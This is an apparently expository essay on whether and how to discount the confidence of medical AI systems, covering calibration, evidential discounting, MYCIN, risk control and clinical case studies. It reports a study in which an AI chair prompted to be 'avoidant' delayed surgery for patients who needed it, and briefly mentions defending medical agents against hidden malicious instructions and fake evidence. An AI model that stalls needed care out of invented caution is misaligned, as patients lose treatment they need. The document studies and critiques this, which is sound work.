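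With three or more possible answers, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives one patient's diagnoses probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, and another's 0.60, 0.40 and 0. At T = 1.5, the top probabilities become 0.524 and 0.567, so the second patient now ranks higher. This reordering is a side effect of the formula, and there is no general reason to expect the new order to be better.

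*MedBayes-Lite* shows that better calibration can do little to improve the ranking of cases by confidence. Its uncertainty layer runs the model many times with random parts of the network switched off, then averages and calibrates the results. Temperature scaling matched the layer's calibration with less computation. The layer did not improve the risk-coverage curve, which shows how the error rate among answered cases changes as the system answers more of them. Averaging several separately trained models ranked cases better than the layer did, but it requires training and running all of them.

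### Shrinking toward a base rate

Shrinkage replaces the model's disease probability p with the weighted average γp + (1 − γ)π, where π is the base rate, the share of similar patients who have the disease. The base rate is the best remaining guess if the model's reading of a patient turns out to be worthless. Multiplying a disease probability by 0.9 is the same formula with γ = 0.9 and π set to zero, so it in effect assumes that the patient is healthy whenever the model's reading is worthless.

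The difference shows most clearly at the low end. If the model puts a patient's risk at 0.02 and the base rate is 0.10, the methods in the table give:

- constant factor: 0.018
- shrinkage: 0.028
- temperature scaling: 0.069

Shrinkage moves the estimate toward what is normal for such patients. Temperature scaling moves it toward 0.5, however rare the disease is.

The hospital that discharges anyone whose probability of serious disease is below 2% would wrongly send home a patient at 2.4% if it multiplied by 0.8, because the result is 1.92%. Shrinkage with γ = 0.8 and a base rate π of 10% gives that patient 3.9%, so the patient stays. But the formula never gives a value below (1 − γ)π, which is 2% here, so the hospital would discharge nobody. With γ = 0.95, the minimum is 0.5%. The patient at 2.4% gets 2.8% and stays, while a patient at 1% gets 1.5% and goes home.

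Pulling every patient's confidence toward a single base rate keeps the patients in the same order, but using a different base rate for each group can change the order. With γ = 0.8, a patient at 0.30 from a group with a base rate of 0.05 drops to 0.25, while a patient at 0.29 from a group with a base rate of 0.30 stays at about 0.29. The new order reflects real information, provided that the base rates are right and the model hadn't already taken them into account.

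### Moving the removed share to "unknown"

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence, published in 1976, distinguishes these cases by dividing one unit of belief among the possible answers and "unknown". Discounting a source multiplies the belief it assigns to each answer by a reliability β between 0 and 1 and moves the remainder to "unknown". With β = 0.9, an opinion of 0.60 for a clot and 0.40 against becomes 0.54 for, 0.36 against and 0.10 unknown.

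*Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and reliability learning* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) explains the formula using two cases: if the source is reliable, we adopt its opinion, and if it isn't, we know nothing. Weighting the first case by β and the second by 1 − β gives the discounted belief.

This version of the discount best fits its supporters' intentions. Belief in "clot" and belief in "no clot" both fall, so doubt about the model can't be mistaken for evidence that the patient is well. A system could require a belief of, say, 0.75 before acting on either answer and refer all other patients. This advantage is lost if later software converts the beliefs back into probabilities. Huang and colleagues' method gives 0.58 for the clot in this example, the same result as shrinking the original 0.60 partway toward 0.5.

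*Contextual discounting* uses a separate β for each condition the patient might have, whereas a single β implies that the source is equally reliable for all of them. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a patient has either a heart disease or a lung disease, and a cardiologist's belief is 0.7 for heart, 0.2 for lung and 0.1 unknown. The cardiologist is fully reliable if the disease is in the heart, but only 60% reliable if it is in the lung. After discounting, the belief is 0.42 for heart, 0.20 for lung and 0.38 unknown.

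The belief in heart disease falls, even though that is the cardiologist's speciality, because a cardiologist who is poor at recognising lung disease may well mistake it for heart disease. This weakness gives no reason to doubt the cardiologist's suspicion of lung disease. A constant factor of 0.6 would have cut both beliefs, to 0.42 and 0.12.

Huang, Denoeux and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence fusion with contextual discounting for multi-modality medical image segmentation*, had a network learn these reliabilities from data. The task was to mark the parts of a brain tumour on 1,251 patients' scans, using four types of MRI image for each patient. Every reliability started at 0.5, and training moved it up or down:

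| Type of MRI image | Enhancing tumour | Swelling around the tumour | Dead or non-enhancing core |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T1 with contrast dye | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| T1 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| T2 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FLAIR | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

The FLAIR image is useful for swelling and nearly useless for the other two, which agrees with what radiologists know about it. Suppose it gives enhancing tumour a plausibility of only 0.10 at some point in the brain. With a β of 0.07, discounting raises this to 1 − β + β × 0.10, or about 0.94. The system multiplies the plausibilities from the four images, so a value this close to 1 has little effect on the result. The same 0.10 from the contrast image would stay at 0.10 and nearly rule out enhancing tumour.

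Because the factors differ between sources, they can change the final answer, which a constant applied at the end can't do. The measured gains were small. The Dice score, which measures overlap with the experts' markings on a scale to 100, rose from 87.5 to 88.4 with one base network and from 89.7 to 90.1 with another. Expected calibration error fell from 2.35% to 2.04% and from 4.46% to 4.05%. In the first comparison, the new system had four times as many parameters as the network it was compared with, and Huang and colleagues didn't test the same system without the discounting, so some of the improvement may come from the larger network.

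### MYCIN's certainty factors

MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise on antibiotics, multiplied confidence by numbers below one throughout its reasoning. Its knowledge consisted of rules, most of which carried a certainty factor from −1 to +1. Under one rule in Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, a rod-shaped, gram-negative organism that grows in air is probably one of the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria, with a factor of 0.8.

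MYCIN took the certainty of a rule's least certain condition and multiplied it by the rule's factor. If a doctor was sure of the stain and the shape but only 0.7 certain that the organism grew in air, a rule with a factor of 0.8 gave its conclusion a certainty of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. MYCIN also ignored a rule if the certainty of its conditions was 0.2 or less, mainly to avoid pursuing weak leads and asking the doctor pointless questions.

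When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their results X and Y as X + Y(1 − X). A second rule contributing 0.50 would raise the 0.56 to 0.78. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book on MYCIN, points out that this total quickly approaches 1 as rules accumulate, however small their factors. Discounting each piece of evidence instead of the final answer may therefore barely lower the total. Ten rules contributing 0.5 each give 0.999, and using a safety factor of 0.8 to cut each contribution to 0.4 only lowers the total to 0.994. The chapter mentions that designers could add damping factors to slow this growth, but MYCIN's team never did because the problem never became serious for infections.

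The gate could also make MYCIN drop a well-supported conclusion because of one opposing rule. The original version subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it. If several rules had brought a conclusion to 0.999, a single opposing rule at 0.8 would cut it to 0.199, just below the gate. In about 1977 the team began dividing the difference by one minus the smaller of the two numbers, which gives 0.995 in this example.

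Nobody could tell what one of MYCIN's factors stood for, just as nobody could with an unexplained 0.8 in a hospital's policy. According to the chapter, a factor of 0.2 could mean that the evidence raised the probability by 20%, or that the expert was only 20% sure there was any connection. Some factors also included the cost of errors. The experts gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often kills and resists most common antibiotics, so that MYCIN would consider it when choosing treatment. Critics objected that such judgements were "buried" in the numbers.

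MYCIN nevertheless made good decisions, and the team began to question how much those decisions depended on the exact factors. The experts don't seem to have chosen them very precisely, since the values clustered around 0.8 and 0.2, except in rules that were certain. But unlike a constant safety factor, MYCIN's factors varied from rule to rule, so they could change which organism ranked highest.

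### Factors that depend on the case

The obvious remedy for a constant's blindness to the individual patient is a factor that changes with the case. Hu (2026), in *Research on Security Enhancement Methods*, proposes one for medical agents based on language models. The aim is to resist manipulated inputs, such as hidden malicious instructions, confusing drug names and fake evidence. The system multiplies the model's raw confidence by:

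1 − 0.3 × risk + 0.4 × evidence + 0.3 × consistency

Risk measures how suspicious the input looks, evidence is the average credibility of the medical sources the system retrieves, and consistency measures how well the answer agrees with a database of medical knowledge.

The multiplier usually exceeds one, even though it looks like a discount for risky cases. If all three scores lie between 0 and 1, it ranges from 0.7 to 1.7. Even without the consistency term, it exceeds one whenever the evidence score is more than three quarters of the risk score. Hu requires a consistency of at least 0.8, which adds at least 0.24 to the multiplier. For answers that meet this requirement, the multiplier falls below one only if the risk score is above 0.8 and the evidence score is below 0.15.

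An input with a risk of 0.6, enough to trigger the system's own warning, and evidence and consistency scores of 0.8 gets a multiplier of 1 − 0.18 + 0.32 + 0.24 = 1.38. That lifts a raw confidence of 0.51 past Hu's gate of 0.70, so the formula makes the system less cautious about a suspicious input. A raw confidence of 0.99 becomes 1.37, which can't be a probability, and Hu states no cap. Dividing the multiplier by 1.7 would keep it between 0.41 and 1, so it could never raise confidence, but the gate would then need a new threshold.

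The results give some support to using case information. The full system was right 92.3% of the time, and 8.7% of attacks succeeded. Removing the reweighting lowered accuracy by 4.4% and raised the attack success rate by 6.9%. The formula can reorder cases by confidence, and the extra information may well have improved the order. But Hu reports neither calibration nor any measure of ranking, so the gains could also come from a better-placed cut-off.

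### Training a model to be cautious

Developers can also train a model to be cautious by penalising overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) did this in *UNIGUARD* for a guardrail, a small model that labels the inputs and actions of other AI systems as safe or unsafe. Their test wasn't medical, but a guardrail can similarly either decide a case itself or pass it to a person.

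They wrote each training case in several formats, for example as a user's request and as a log of an agent's actions. The target for the model's confidence c on one version was r, the average probability that it gave to the correct label on other versions of the same case. Leaving out a small tolerance of 0.05, the penalty was:

- 0.2 × (c − r)² if c was above r
- 0.1 × (r − c)² if c was below r

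The uneven weights change the best confidence only when r varies. If r is always 0.9 for some kind of case, the best confidence is 0.9 with either set of weights. Suppose instead that r is 0.6 half the time and 0.9 half the time, and the model can't predict which. The best confidence is then 0.75, the average, with equal weights, and 0.70 with the weights above. This kind of training therefore lowers confidence most where reliability is hardest to predict, whereas a constant factor lowers confidence by the same proportion in every case.

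Without this penalty, the model's stated confidence was much less accurate, but its labels were about as good. Expected calibration error was 18.5 to 28.1 percentage points higher on three benchmarks, while the F1 score stayed within about two points. The penalty also beat temperature scaling on types of input that neither method had seen during tuning, with an average calibration error of 7.9% against 18.5%. Pham and colleagues didn't test a penalty that weights overconfidence and underconfidence equally, so the improvement may come from penalizing calibration error in general rather than from penalizing overconfidence more heavily.

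The penalty also made gates carry over better to new data. Pham and colleagues chose a gate for each model that let it decide at least 80% of development cases. On the new benchmarks, the model trained without the penalty decided only 34% to 42% of cases, while the model trained with it decided 73% to 78%. The first model did better on the cases it decided, as one would expect if those were the easiest. Because the two models decided such different shares of cases, the comparison can't show which one better separates right answers from wrong ones.

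A related proposal puts the asymmetry into the score that people use to judge a model. Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, define a measure that, for a group of cases with the same stated probability p, comes to:

(p − observed share) × ln(p/(1 − p))

For probabilities above 0.5, a positive score means overconfidence and a negative score means underconfidence. A model with 0.99 confidence and 81% accuracy scores +0.83, while one with 0.72 confidence and 90% accuracy scores only −0.17, although confidence and accuracy differ by 0.18 in both cases. Multiplying a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.90 by a factor of 0.8 produces the second case.

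Sumler and colleagues argue that underconfident models are likely to be "safer", though overcautious and statistically inefficient. Their measure shows the limits of this view of safety, because a useless model that outputs 0.5 for every patient scores exactly 0, the same as a perfectly calibrated one. They acknowledge that a score near zero means "safe" rather than well calibrated.

### Asking a model to be cautious

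Writing "you are a cautious physician" in the prompt takes much less effort. Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues tried this with five medical language models in *The Persona Paradox* (2026). The models sorted 1,466 emergency patients with suspected stroke and 201 routine cases into home care, routine care and emergency care. The prompt described either a cautious or a bold emergency physician.

The instruction had little effect, and the direction of the effect varied between models. In triage, where caution should mean sending more people to emergency care, one model sent 72% of cases when cautious and 69% when bold, but in two of the five models the bold version sent more. In three models, both versions sent slightly more than the plain emergency physician did. A designer couldn't rely on such a prompt even to move the cut-off in the right direction.

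The physician's role made more difference. Compared with no persona, prompts describing an emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy on emergency cases by about 20 percentage points and lowered it on primary-care cases by about 10. This would be expected if the prompts made the models more likely to answer "emergency" without making them better at recognising emergencies.

Detailed instructions have far more effect. In *Consistent but Biased* (October 2026), Bai, Zhang and Wang simulated a spine surgery department with seven AI agents, one of which chaired the discussion and made the decision. They varied the chair's instructions, and the department considered 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck three times under each version, always with the same medical evidence. The "avoidant" chair was told to magnify risks, seek more evidence, prefer to avoid surgery and shift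 the decision onto the family.

With no persona, the chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs. The avoidant chair did so in 2% (one of 60 runs), and an "autocratic" chair in 93%. The avoidant chair's one immediate operation was on a patient for whom the chair with no persona chose immediate surgery every time. The autocratic chair chose it in every run except some of those for the three patients for whom the chair with no persona never did. Bai and colleagues conclude that the personas moved the threshold for surgery and largely kept the order of the cases, much as a constant factor would. They didn't grade the decisions as right or wrong, so the results don't show which threshold was best for the patients.

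The avoidant chair mostly delayed. It asked for more tests first in 95% of runs and chose treatment without surgery in only 3%, although it was told to prefer that. The average number of tests rose from 2.8 to 5.1, and the chair brought the family into the decision in 78% of runs, up from none. The model largely chose the default action here, whereas the designer chooses it when there is a gate.

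One patient shows why delaying surgery can be attractive. He was 75, with a worsening gait, a narrowed spinal canal in the neck and signs of excess fluid around the brain. The chair with no persona reached three different conclusions in three runs. In reality, surgeons operated on his neck, his gait kept getting worse, and about a year later they placed a shunt to drain the fluid. The avoidant chair never chose to operate on him immediately, but it also delayed surgery in at least 17 of the 18 runs on patients who clearly needed it.

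Caution also made the department look more reliable. All three runs of a case agreed 90% of the time with the avoidant chair, compared with 50% with no persona. But Bai and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce 86% agreement with the avoidant chair, because it nearly always asks for more tests.

### Steering a model from the inside

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) searched a model that handles images and text for a pattern of activity that distinguishes frightening pictures from neutral ones. Zhou then added that pattern while the model judged photographs of buildings after earthquakes. This test was outside medicine, and caution in it meant raising more alarms.

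The study is useful because it measures separation and cut-off separately, with two quantities from signal detection theory. H is the share of unsafe buildings that the model flags, F is the share of other buildings that it flags by mistake, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve:

- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F), which is higher if the model tells the two groups apart better
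- criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)], which is higher if the model demands more evidence before raising an alarm

Without steering, the model flagged 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings and none of the other 28. With the fear pattern added, it flagged 28 unsafe buildings and 10 others. The criterion dropped from 1.35 to −0.16, and discrimination fell from 1.52 to 1.03. Subtracting the pattern stopped the alarms altogether, while a random pattern of the same strength had no significant effect. Steering therefore moved the cut-off a long way and didn't improve the separation. (The size of the fall in discrimination is uncertain, because F was zero at the start and d′ then depends on a statistical correction.)

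Zhou also compared steering with lowering the threshold on the model's output until it also raised 38 alarms. Thresholding gave a discrimination of 0.53, about half the steered figure. The published numbers imply that it found 25 unsafe buildings with 13 false alarms, against 28 and 10 for steering. A difference of three buildings in a test of 65 is too small to show that steering is the better way to move a cut-off.

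## Choosing the size of the discount

A designer can use past cases with known outcomes to choose a constant factor, but the right value depends on the aim. The factor that makes stated confidence most accurate usually differs from the one that keeps harmful errors under a limit, and there is no reason to expect either to be 0.8.

### The constant that fits the data best

Let Y be 1 if an answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. After a discount, the Brier score of the confidence is the average of (γc − Y)². Writing E[...] for an average over cases, this expands to:

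γ²E[c²] − 2γE[cY] + E[Y²]

This is a parabola in γ. Its slope, 2γE[c²] − 2E[cY], is zero at the lowest point, so the best constant is:

γ* = E[cY]/E[c²]

To calculate the safety factor, the analyst adds up the confidence values of the correct answers and divides that total by the sum of the squared confidence values of all the answers.

For a well-calibrated model, γ* is 1. Answers at confidence c are then right a share c of the time, so E[cY] equals E[c²]. Any other factor raises the Brier score by:

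(1 − γ)²E[c²]

If a calibrated model always reports 0.90, its Brier score is 0.09. A factor of 0.8 lowers the reported confidence to 0.72 and adds (0.90 − 0.72)², or about 0.032, to the score, making it more than a third worse. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes squared calibration error as the gap between a model's Brier score and the score it would have after the best possible recalibration. The extra 0.032 is squared calibration error, and anyone who knows the factor can remove it by dividing by 0.8. *V-ECE* also splits one common measure of calibration error into overconfidence and underconfidence. An analyst needs that split here because only overconfidence calls for a factor below one.

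A constant works less well when a model is overconfident in some places and not in others. Take two equally large groups of answers. The model gives one group a confidence of 0.95, and 85% of those answers are right. It gives the other 0.60, and 60% are right. Then:

- E[cY] = ½(0.95 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.60) = 0.584
- E[c²] = ½(0.95² + 0.60²) = 0.631
- γ* = 0.584/0.631, or about 0.925

| Factor | 0.95 becomes (85% right) | 0.60 becomes (60% right) | Brier score |
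| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.950 | 0.600 | 0.1888 |
| 0.925 | 0.879 | 0.555 | 0.1852 |
| 0.8 | 0.760 | 0.480 | 0.1950 |
| Separate correction for each group | 0.850 | 0.600 | 0.1838 |

The best constant factor leaves the first group overconfident and makes the second group, which was perfectly calibrated, underconfident. If a hospital requires an 87% chance of being right, the answers at 0.95 still pass after the discount, although they are right only 85% of the time. A factor of 0.8 gives a worse Brier score than no discount, even though this model is overconfident.

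The estimate of γ* also has a margin of error. With 200 past cases like these, the 95% range runs from about 0.855 to 0.995, so the data hardly distinguish a substantial discount from none. With 5,000 cases the range narrows to about 0.91 to 0.94. (Both ranges assume that future patients resemble past ones, and calibration often fails when a model moves to a new hospital.)

### Cautious calibration

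The Brier score penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally. Supporters of a discount would argue that overconfidence is worse in medicine, so a designer should deliberately lean towards underconfidence. Allikivi, Järve and Kull (2024), in *Cautious Calibration in Binary Classification*, make the case for leaning this way mathematically and give a method for choosing how far to lean. Their motivating example is a self-driving car that sets its speed according to its confidence that the road is clear.

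The car chooses a risk level ξ. It gains ξ if the road is clear and loses ξ to the power l if it isn't, where l sets how fast the losses grow. If the chance of a clear road is c, the best choice is:

ξ = (c/(l(1 − c)))^(1/(l − 1))

With l = 2, this is c/(2(1 − c)). The term 1 − c makes the formula very sensitive near 1. An estimate of 0.99 instead of 0.98 halves the apparent chance of an obstacle, so the car roughly doubles its risk level. Here is what happens if the true chance is 0.98:

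| Estimate | Risk level chosen | Average outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 | 16.2 | 10.6 |
| 0.98 (correct) | 24.5 | 12.0 |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | −0.5 |

Underestimating the chance by 0.01 lowers the average outcome slightly, while overestimating it by 0.01 eliminates the whole gain. The loss from overestimating is much larger closer to 1. If the true chance is 0.985 and the estimate is 0.995, the average outcome is about −50, compared with 16 for a correct estimate.

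A factor of 0.8 would prevent these disasters, but it would give up 85% of the possible gain to guard against an error of 0.01. It lowers the estimate from 0.99 to 0.792, so the car picks a risk level of 1.9 and the average outcome is 1.8.

The argument for leaning low is also much weaker for a system with a simple gate, because it only decides whether to act and doesn't take bigger risks as its confidence rises. If the gate t is set from C_FP and C_FN, treating a patient whose true probability p is slightly below it adds an expected loss of (t − p) × (C_FP + C_FN). Failing to treat a patient slightly above it adds (p − t) times the same sum. With the earlier values of 7 and 3 units, an error of 0.01 in either direction adds at most 0.1 unit per patient. Leaning low therefore makes most sense when the AI decides how aggressive to be, such as by choosing a dose.

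#### Computing the lower bound

Allikivi and colleagues replace each estimate with a number that the true probability very probably exceeds. Their simplest version uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard statistical limit from 1934:

1. Sort held-out cases by the model's score.
2. For a given case, take the m cases that end with it, so that all the others score the same or lower.
3. Count how many of the m turned out positive (or, for confidence, how many answers were right). Call this number s.
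4. Find the probability at which a count of s or more would occur only 1% of the time. This is the lower bound at 99% certainty.

If 999 of 1,000 answers were right, the bound is about 0.993. If the true chance were any lower, a result this good would turn up less than once in a hundred tries. In software, the bound is the 1% point of a beta distribution with parameters s and m − s + 1. (The paper prints this as the "q'th quantile" with q = 0.99, which would give 0.9999 here. The 0.993 in its own example matches the 1 − q quantile.)

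The method uses only cases that score the same or lower. A model's accuracy should rise with its score, so these cases can only lower the bound. If an analyst instead grouped neighbouring cases in a bin and gave them all the same bound, that bound could be too high for the lowest-scoring cases in the bin.

Expressed as a factor, the discount shrinks as the evidence grows. In each row of this table, 95% of past answers were right:

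| Past answers | Right | Lower bound (99%) | Bound divided by 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 19 | 0.711 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 95 | 0.874 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 0.932 | 0.98 |

A factor near 0.8 can be reasonable when a designer has only a couple of dozen comparable cases. With a thousand cases, that factor is far too low unless something other than sampling error justifies it, such as a known difference between the patients in those cases and the patients the AI is now assessing.

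#### How often the methods overestimated

The true probabilities are unknown in real data, so Allikivi and colleagues used synthetic data with known probabilities. They generated 100 curves linking a model's score to the true probability, all between 0.9 and 1, and drew 500 calibration sets of 10,000 cases from each, for 50,000 sets in total. In each set, they checked whether each method overestimated the true probability at one randomly chosen position. At 99% certainty, a cautious method should overestimate less than 1% of the time.

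| Method | Overestimates | After further lowering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clopper-Pearson on cases scoring the same or lower | 0.19% | 0.007% |
| Highest such bound over several window sizes, with a correction | 0.63% | 0.007% |
| Clopper-Pearson on ordinary bins | 2.0% | 0.68% |
| Clopper-Pearson on merged bins | 8.9% | 8.5% |
| Simplified Venn-Abers (recalibration with one extra negative case) | 40% | 39% |
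| Beta calibration | 51% | 46% |
| Isotonic calibration | 55% | 49% |
| Logistic calibration | 50% | 49% |

(The last column caps very high estimates and, where needed, forces estimates to rise with the score. Both steps can only lower them.)

How often an estimate is too high matters less than how much harm follows when it is. Beta, isotonic and logistic calibration aim to be right on average, so, as expected, their estimates were too high about half the time. Calibration with ordinary bins seldom overestimated after its estimates were lowered further, but some of its overestimates were large, and it produced some very bad outcomes in the simulated driving task.

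Both of the methods Allikivi and colleagues proposed kept the outcome from going negative in all but the worst 1% of cases, but this caution lowered the average outcome. The method also needs a lot of data. With windows of 2,000 cases, the bound can't exceed about 0.998 even if every answer is right, so a gate of 0.999 would block every answer.

The data were entirely synthetic, and there seems to be no direct follow-up on patients. The nearest later work is *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025), which sorts a model's answers into probably right and probably wrong, then makes only the probably wrong ones underconfident by pulling them towards maximum uncertainty. In its tests, about 60% of the answers in the probably wrong group were right, and a very strong pull kept the system from ever recognising them as reliable, which is a problem with any strong discount.

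### Setting a limit on harmful errors

A hospital may care less about accurate confidence than about guaranteeing a limit on errors, for example that at most 1% of patients without a clot will get a clot-dissolving drug. *Risk control* methods choose a gate that meets such a limit. For a given designer's gate t, choosing the effective gate t/γ also determines the factor γ. If the designer's gate is 0.75 and the effective gate needed to meet the limit is 0.90, γ is 0.75/0.90, or about 0.83.

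The procedure is simple:

1. Define the harmful error, set a limit on its rate (say 1%) and decide how sure to be of meeting it (say 90%).
2. Collect patients with known outcomes whom nobody used to train or tune the model.
3. Start with a gate so strict that the system never acts, and lower it in small steps.
4. At each step, count the harmful errors the system would have made, and compute an upper bound on the true error rate. The Clopper-Pearson method works here too, from the other side.
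5. Stop when the bound passes the limit, and keep the last gate that met it.

With 1,000 held-out patients without a clot, this allows at most 5 wrong treatments. Ten would match the 1% limit exactly, but a system whose true error rate is above 1% could easily get that result by luck.

*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) gives a more lenient formula. The hospital picks the most aggressive setting whose average loss on n held-out cases is no more than ε − (1 − ε)/n, where ε is the limit. For 1,000 patients and a limit of 1%, that allows 9 errors. However, the guarantee is weaker. The expected error rate is at most 1% averaged over all the sets of patients the hospital might have collected, but the gate it ends up with may well exceed the limit.

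#### How many patients it takes

A short record without errors is weak evidence that the error rate is low. If the true error rate were α, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases would be (1 − α)ⁿ. To be 90% sure that the rate is below 1%, a hospital needs (0.99)ⁿ to be at most 0.10, which takes 230 cases without an error. Being 95% sure takes 299. If there is one error among the cases, being 90% sure takes 388.

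The cases used to set the discount must be ones in which the error could have occurred. To limit missed disease to 1%, a hospital needs data on at least 230 patients who have the disease. If 3% of its patients have it, the hospital must follow more than 7,600 people. Many hospitals that adopt a medical AI would need some time to collect enough of their own data to set this limit.

#### Why stricter isn't always safer for the cases answered

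The procedure works because lowering the gate never reduces the number of harmful errors. But raising the gate can increase the error rate among answered cases, because it removes right answers as well as wrong ones. Say a system answers 100 cases at a gate of 0.90 and gets 4 wrong, an error rate of 4%. At 0.95 it answers only 40 of them and gets 2 wrong, so the rate rises to 5%. This can happen by chance in a small sample, or because the model ranks its most confident answers poorly.

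An analyst who controls this rate therefore can't just lower the gate until something goes wrong. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) treats classification with abstention as one of the most important cases of this problem. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) show that when an analyst tries m gates on n cases, the error rate can exceed its target by an amount of the order of √(log(m)/n). Using four times as many cases halves this excess, while trying 100 gates instead of 10 makes it about 1.4 times as large.

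Other methods set more than the threshold for answering. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which cases to answer and another to decide how many possible answers to list for each. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) covers choosing both an abstention threshold and a risk threshold, and includes a known cost for each abstention. Designers who know the cost of a referral could include it directly, which they can't do with a safety factor of 0.8 alone.

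#### Adjusting the factor during use

Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that adjusts itself after every decision:

new setting = old setting + η × (ε − loss)

The loss is between 0 and 1, ε is the limit on its average, η is the step size, and a higher setting means more aggressive decisions. A hospital could use γ as the setting. With a limit of 1% and a step size of 0.05, each harmless decision would raise γ by 0.0005 and each harmful one would lower it by 0.0495, so one harmful decision would cancel the increases from 99 harmless ones. Over time the average loss settles at or below the limit, even if the patients change, provided that some setting is safe.

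This rule is attractive where patients differ from those in the tuning data. But the hospital has to learn promptly whether each decision did harm, and with a missed cancer that can take years. The rule also keeps loosening as long as nothing goes wrong, so in effect it uses up whatever error allowance it has. Lekeufack and colleagues tested it on non-medical tasks where mistakes show up quickly: robots steering around pedestrians, a factory conveyor belt and stock trading.

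### A test in gallbladder surgery

A limit on the average error rate can still leave some patients with far more than the average risk. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) show this for keyhole removal of the gallbladder in *When accuracy hides risk*. The most feared complication is an injury to the bile duct, usually because the surgeon mistook one structure for another. Surgeons should therefore obtain the *critical view of safety* before placing the first clip. This view requires, among other things, that they can see only two structures entering the gallbladder. An AI analyzes the video and either confirms that the surgeon has this view or prompts the surgeon to verify it.

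Xiang and colleagues used 1,000 videos from 54 institutions. Each video showed the 90 seconds before the first clip. Three experts from a pool of 20 had judged whether the view in each video was adequate, and the majority judgment counted as correct. The researchers were most concerned about *disputed* videos, in which two experts judged the view inadequate but the third accepted it. They chose thresholds on 700 videos, locked the whole analysis, and only then downloaded the labels for the other 300.

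The ordinary threshold limited wrong confirmations to 10% on average. The stricter "certified" threshold had to meet that limit with 90% certainty in each of several groups, including the disputed videos and videos from particular countries and equipment makers. It also limited confirmations that came too early.

| Result on the 300 test videos | Ordinary threshold | Certified threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
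| Inadequate views wrongly confirmed | 25 of 238 | 7 of 238 |
| Disputed videos wrongly confirmed | 8 of 39 | 2 of 39 |
| Adequate views confirmed in time | 35% | 10% |
| Confirmations that were right | 29 of 54 | 8 of 15 |

The ordinary threshold stayed within its intended error limit on average but exceeded it for disputed videos, where it let through 21% of the confirmations it should have withheld. According to the majority, all eight wrongly confirmed videos lacked a required element, and in five it was the view of exactly two structures.

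A more accurate model wouldn't necessarily make fewer errors on disputed videos. If 27% of inadequate videos are disputed and the overall limit on wrongly confirming inadequate videos is 10%, a model that wrongly confirms 6% of the clear-cut ones can wrongly confirm 21% of the disputed ones. If the model improves to 3% on the clear-cut videos, the same limit allows 29% on the disputed ones. Xiang and colleagues prove that errors on disputed videos rise in this way under certain assumptions about how experts vote. Among their 11 models, the more accurate ones tended to make more errors on disputed videos, but the correlation was uncertain.

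The certified rule still applies a single threshold to every video, so a constant factor could reproduce it exactly. The choice of which errors to count when setting that threshold protected the disputed videos. Someone who picked a factor of 0.8 because it sounded safe might have set the threshold too high or too low, with no way to tell.

The protection reduced the share of adequate views that the system confirmed in time from about a third to a tenth. About half of the confirmations were still wrong, because the stricter threshold removed right and wrong ones in nearly equal proportion. When Xiang and colleagues tried to limit the error rate among confirmations directly, they found no threshold they could certify, even with a limit of 30%.

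The samples are also small. Two errors in 39 videos are compatible with a true error rate of up to 15%, and the 135 disputed videos used to choose the threshold were enough for an error limit of 10% or 5%, but not 1%. The test videos had a smaller share of disputed cases than the tuning videos, so the mathematical guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the result. Xiang and colleagues measured agreement with experts, not injuries, and don't present the system as ready for surgeons.

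### Separate targets for ruling disease in and out

Screening needs two cut-offs, as in the clot example. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a tool for choosing both, the safety-aware ROC, in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*. Clinicians state how often a positive result must be right and how often a negative one must be right, for example 95% and 99%. The software searches local data for the widest range of high scores and the widest range of low scores that meet these targets. A person reviews patients whose scores fall in the "gray zone" between the two ranges.

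Kim and colleagues tested two AI products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration on 1,000 mammography cases. The first product was better overall at distinguishing patients with cancer from those without, with an AUROC of 0.928 against 0.882. But when the products were not allowed to miss any cancers, the first could rule out cancer in only 167 cases, while the second could do so in 290. At targets below 95%, the first product did better. A constant factor would not have revealed these differences, because they depend on how each product's scores are distributed at the extremes.

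The 100% target deserves some scepticism. Missing no cancers in 290 cases is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true miss rate of up to about 1%, and the uncertainty is greater still because Kim and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same cases. They acknowledge that thresholds this extreme rest on few cases and may be unstable, that the results depend on how common cancer is, and that their current method has no finite-sample guarantee. They suggest adding risk control to provide one.

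Targets of this kind also apply to a whole range of scores, not to each patient in it. If 90 flagged patients have a 98% chance of cancer and 10 have a 70% chance, the average is 95.2% and the group meets a 95% target. A cost-based gate would evaluate the patients at 70% separately and might well send them to a doctor.

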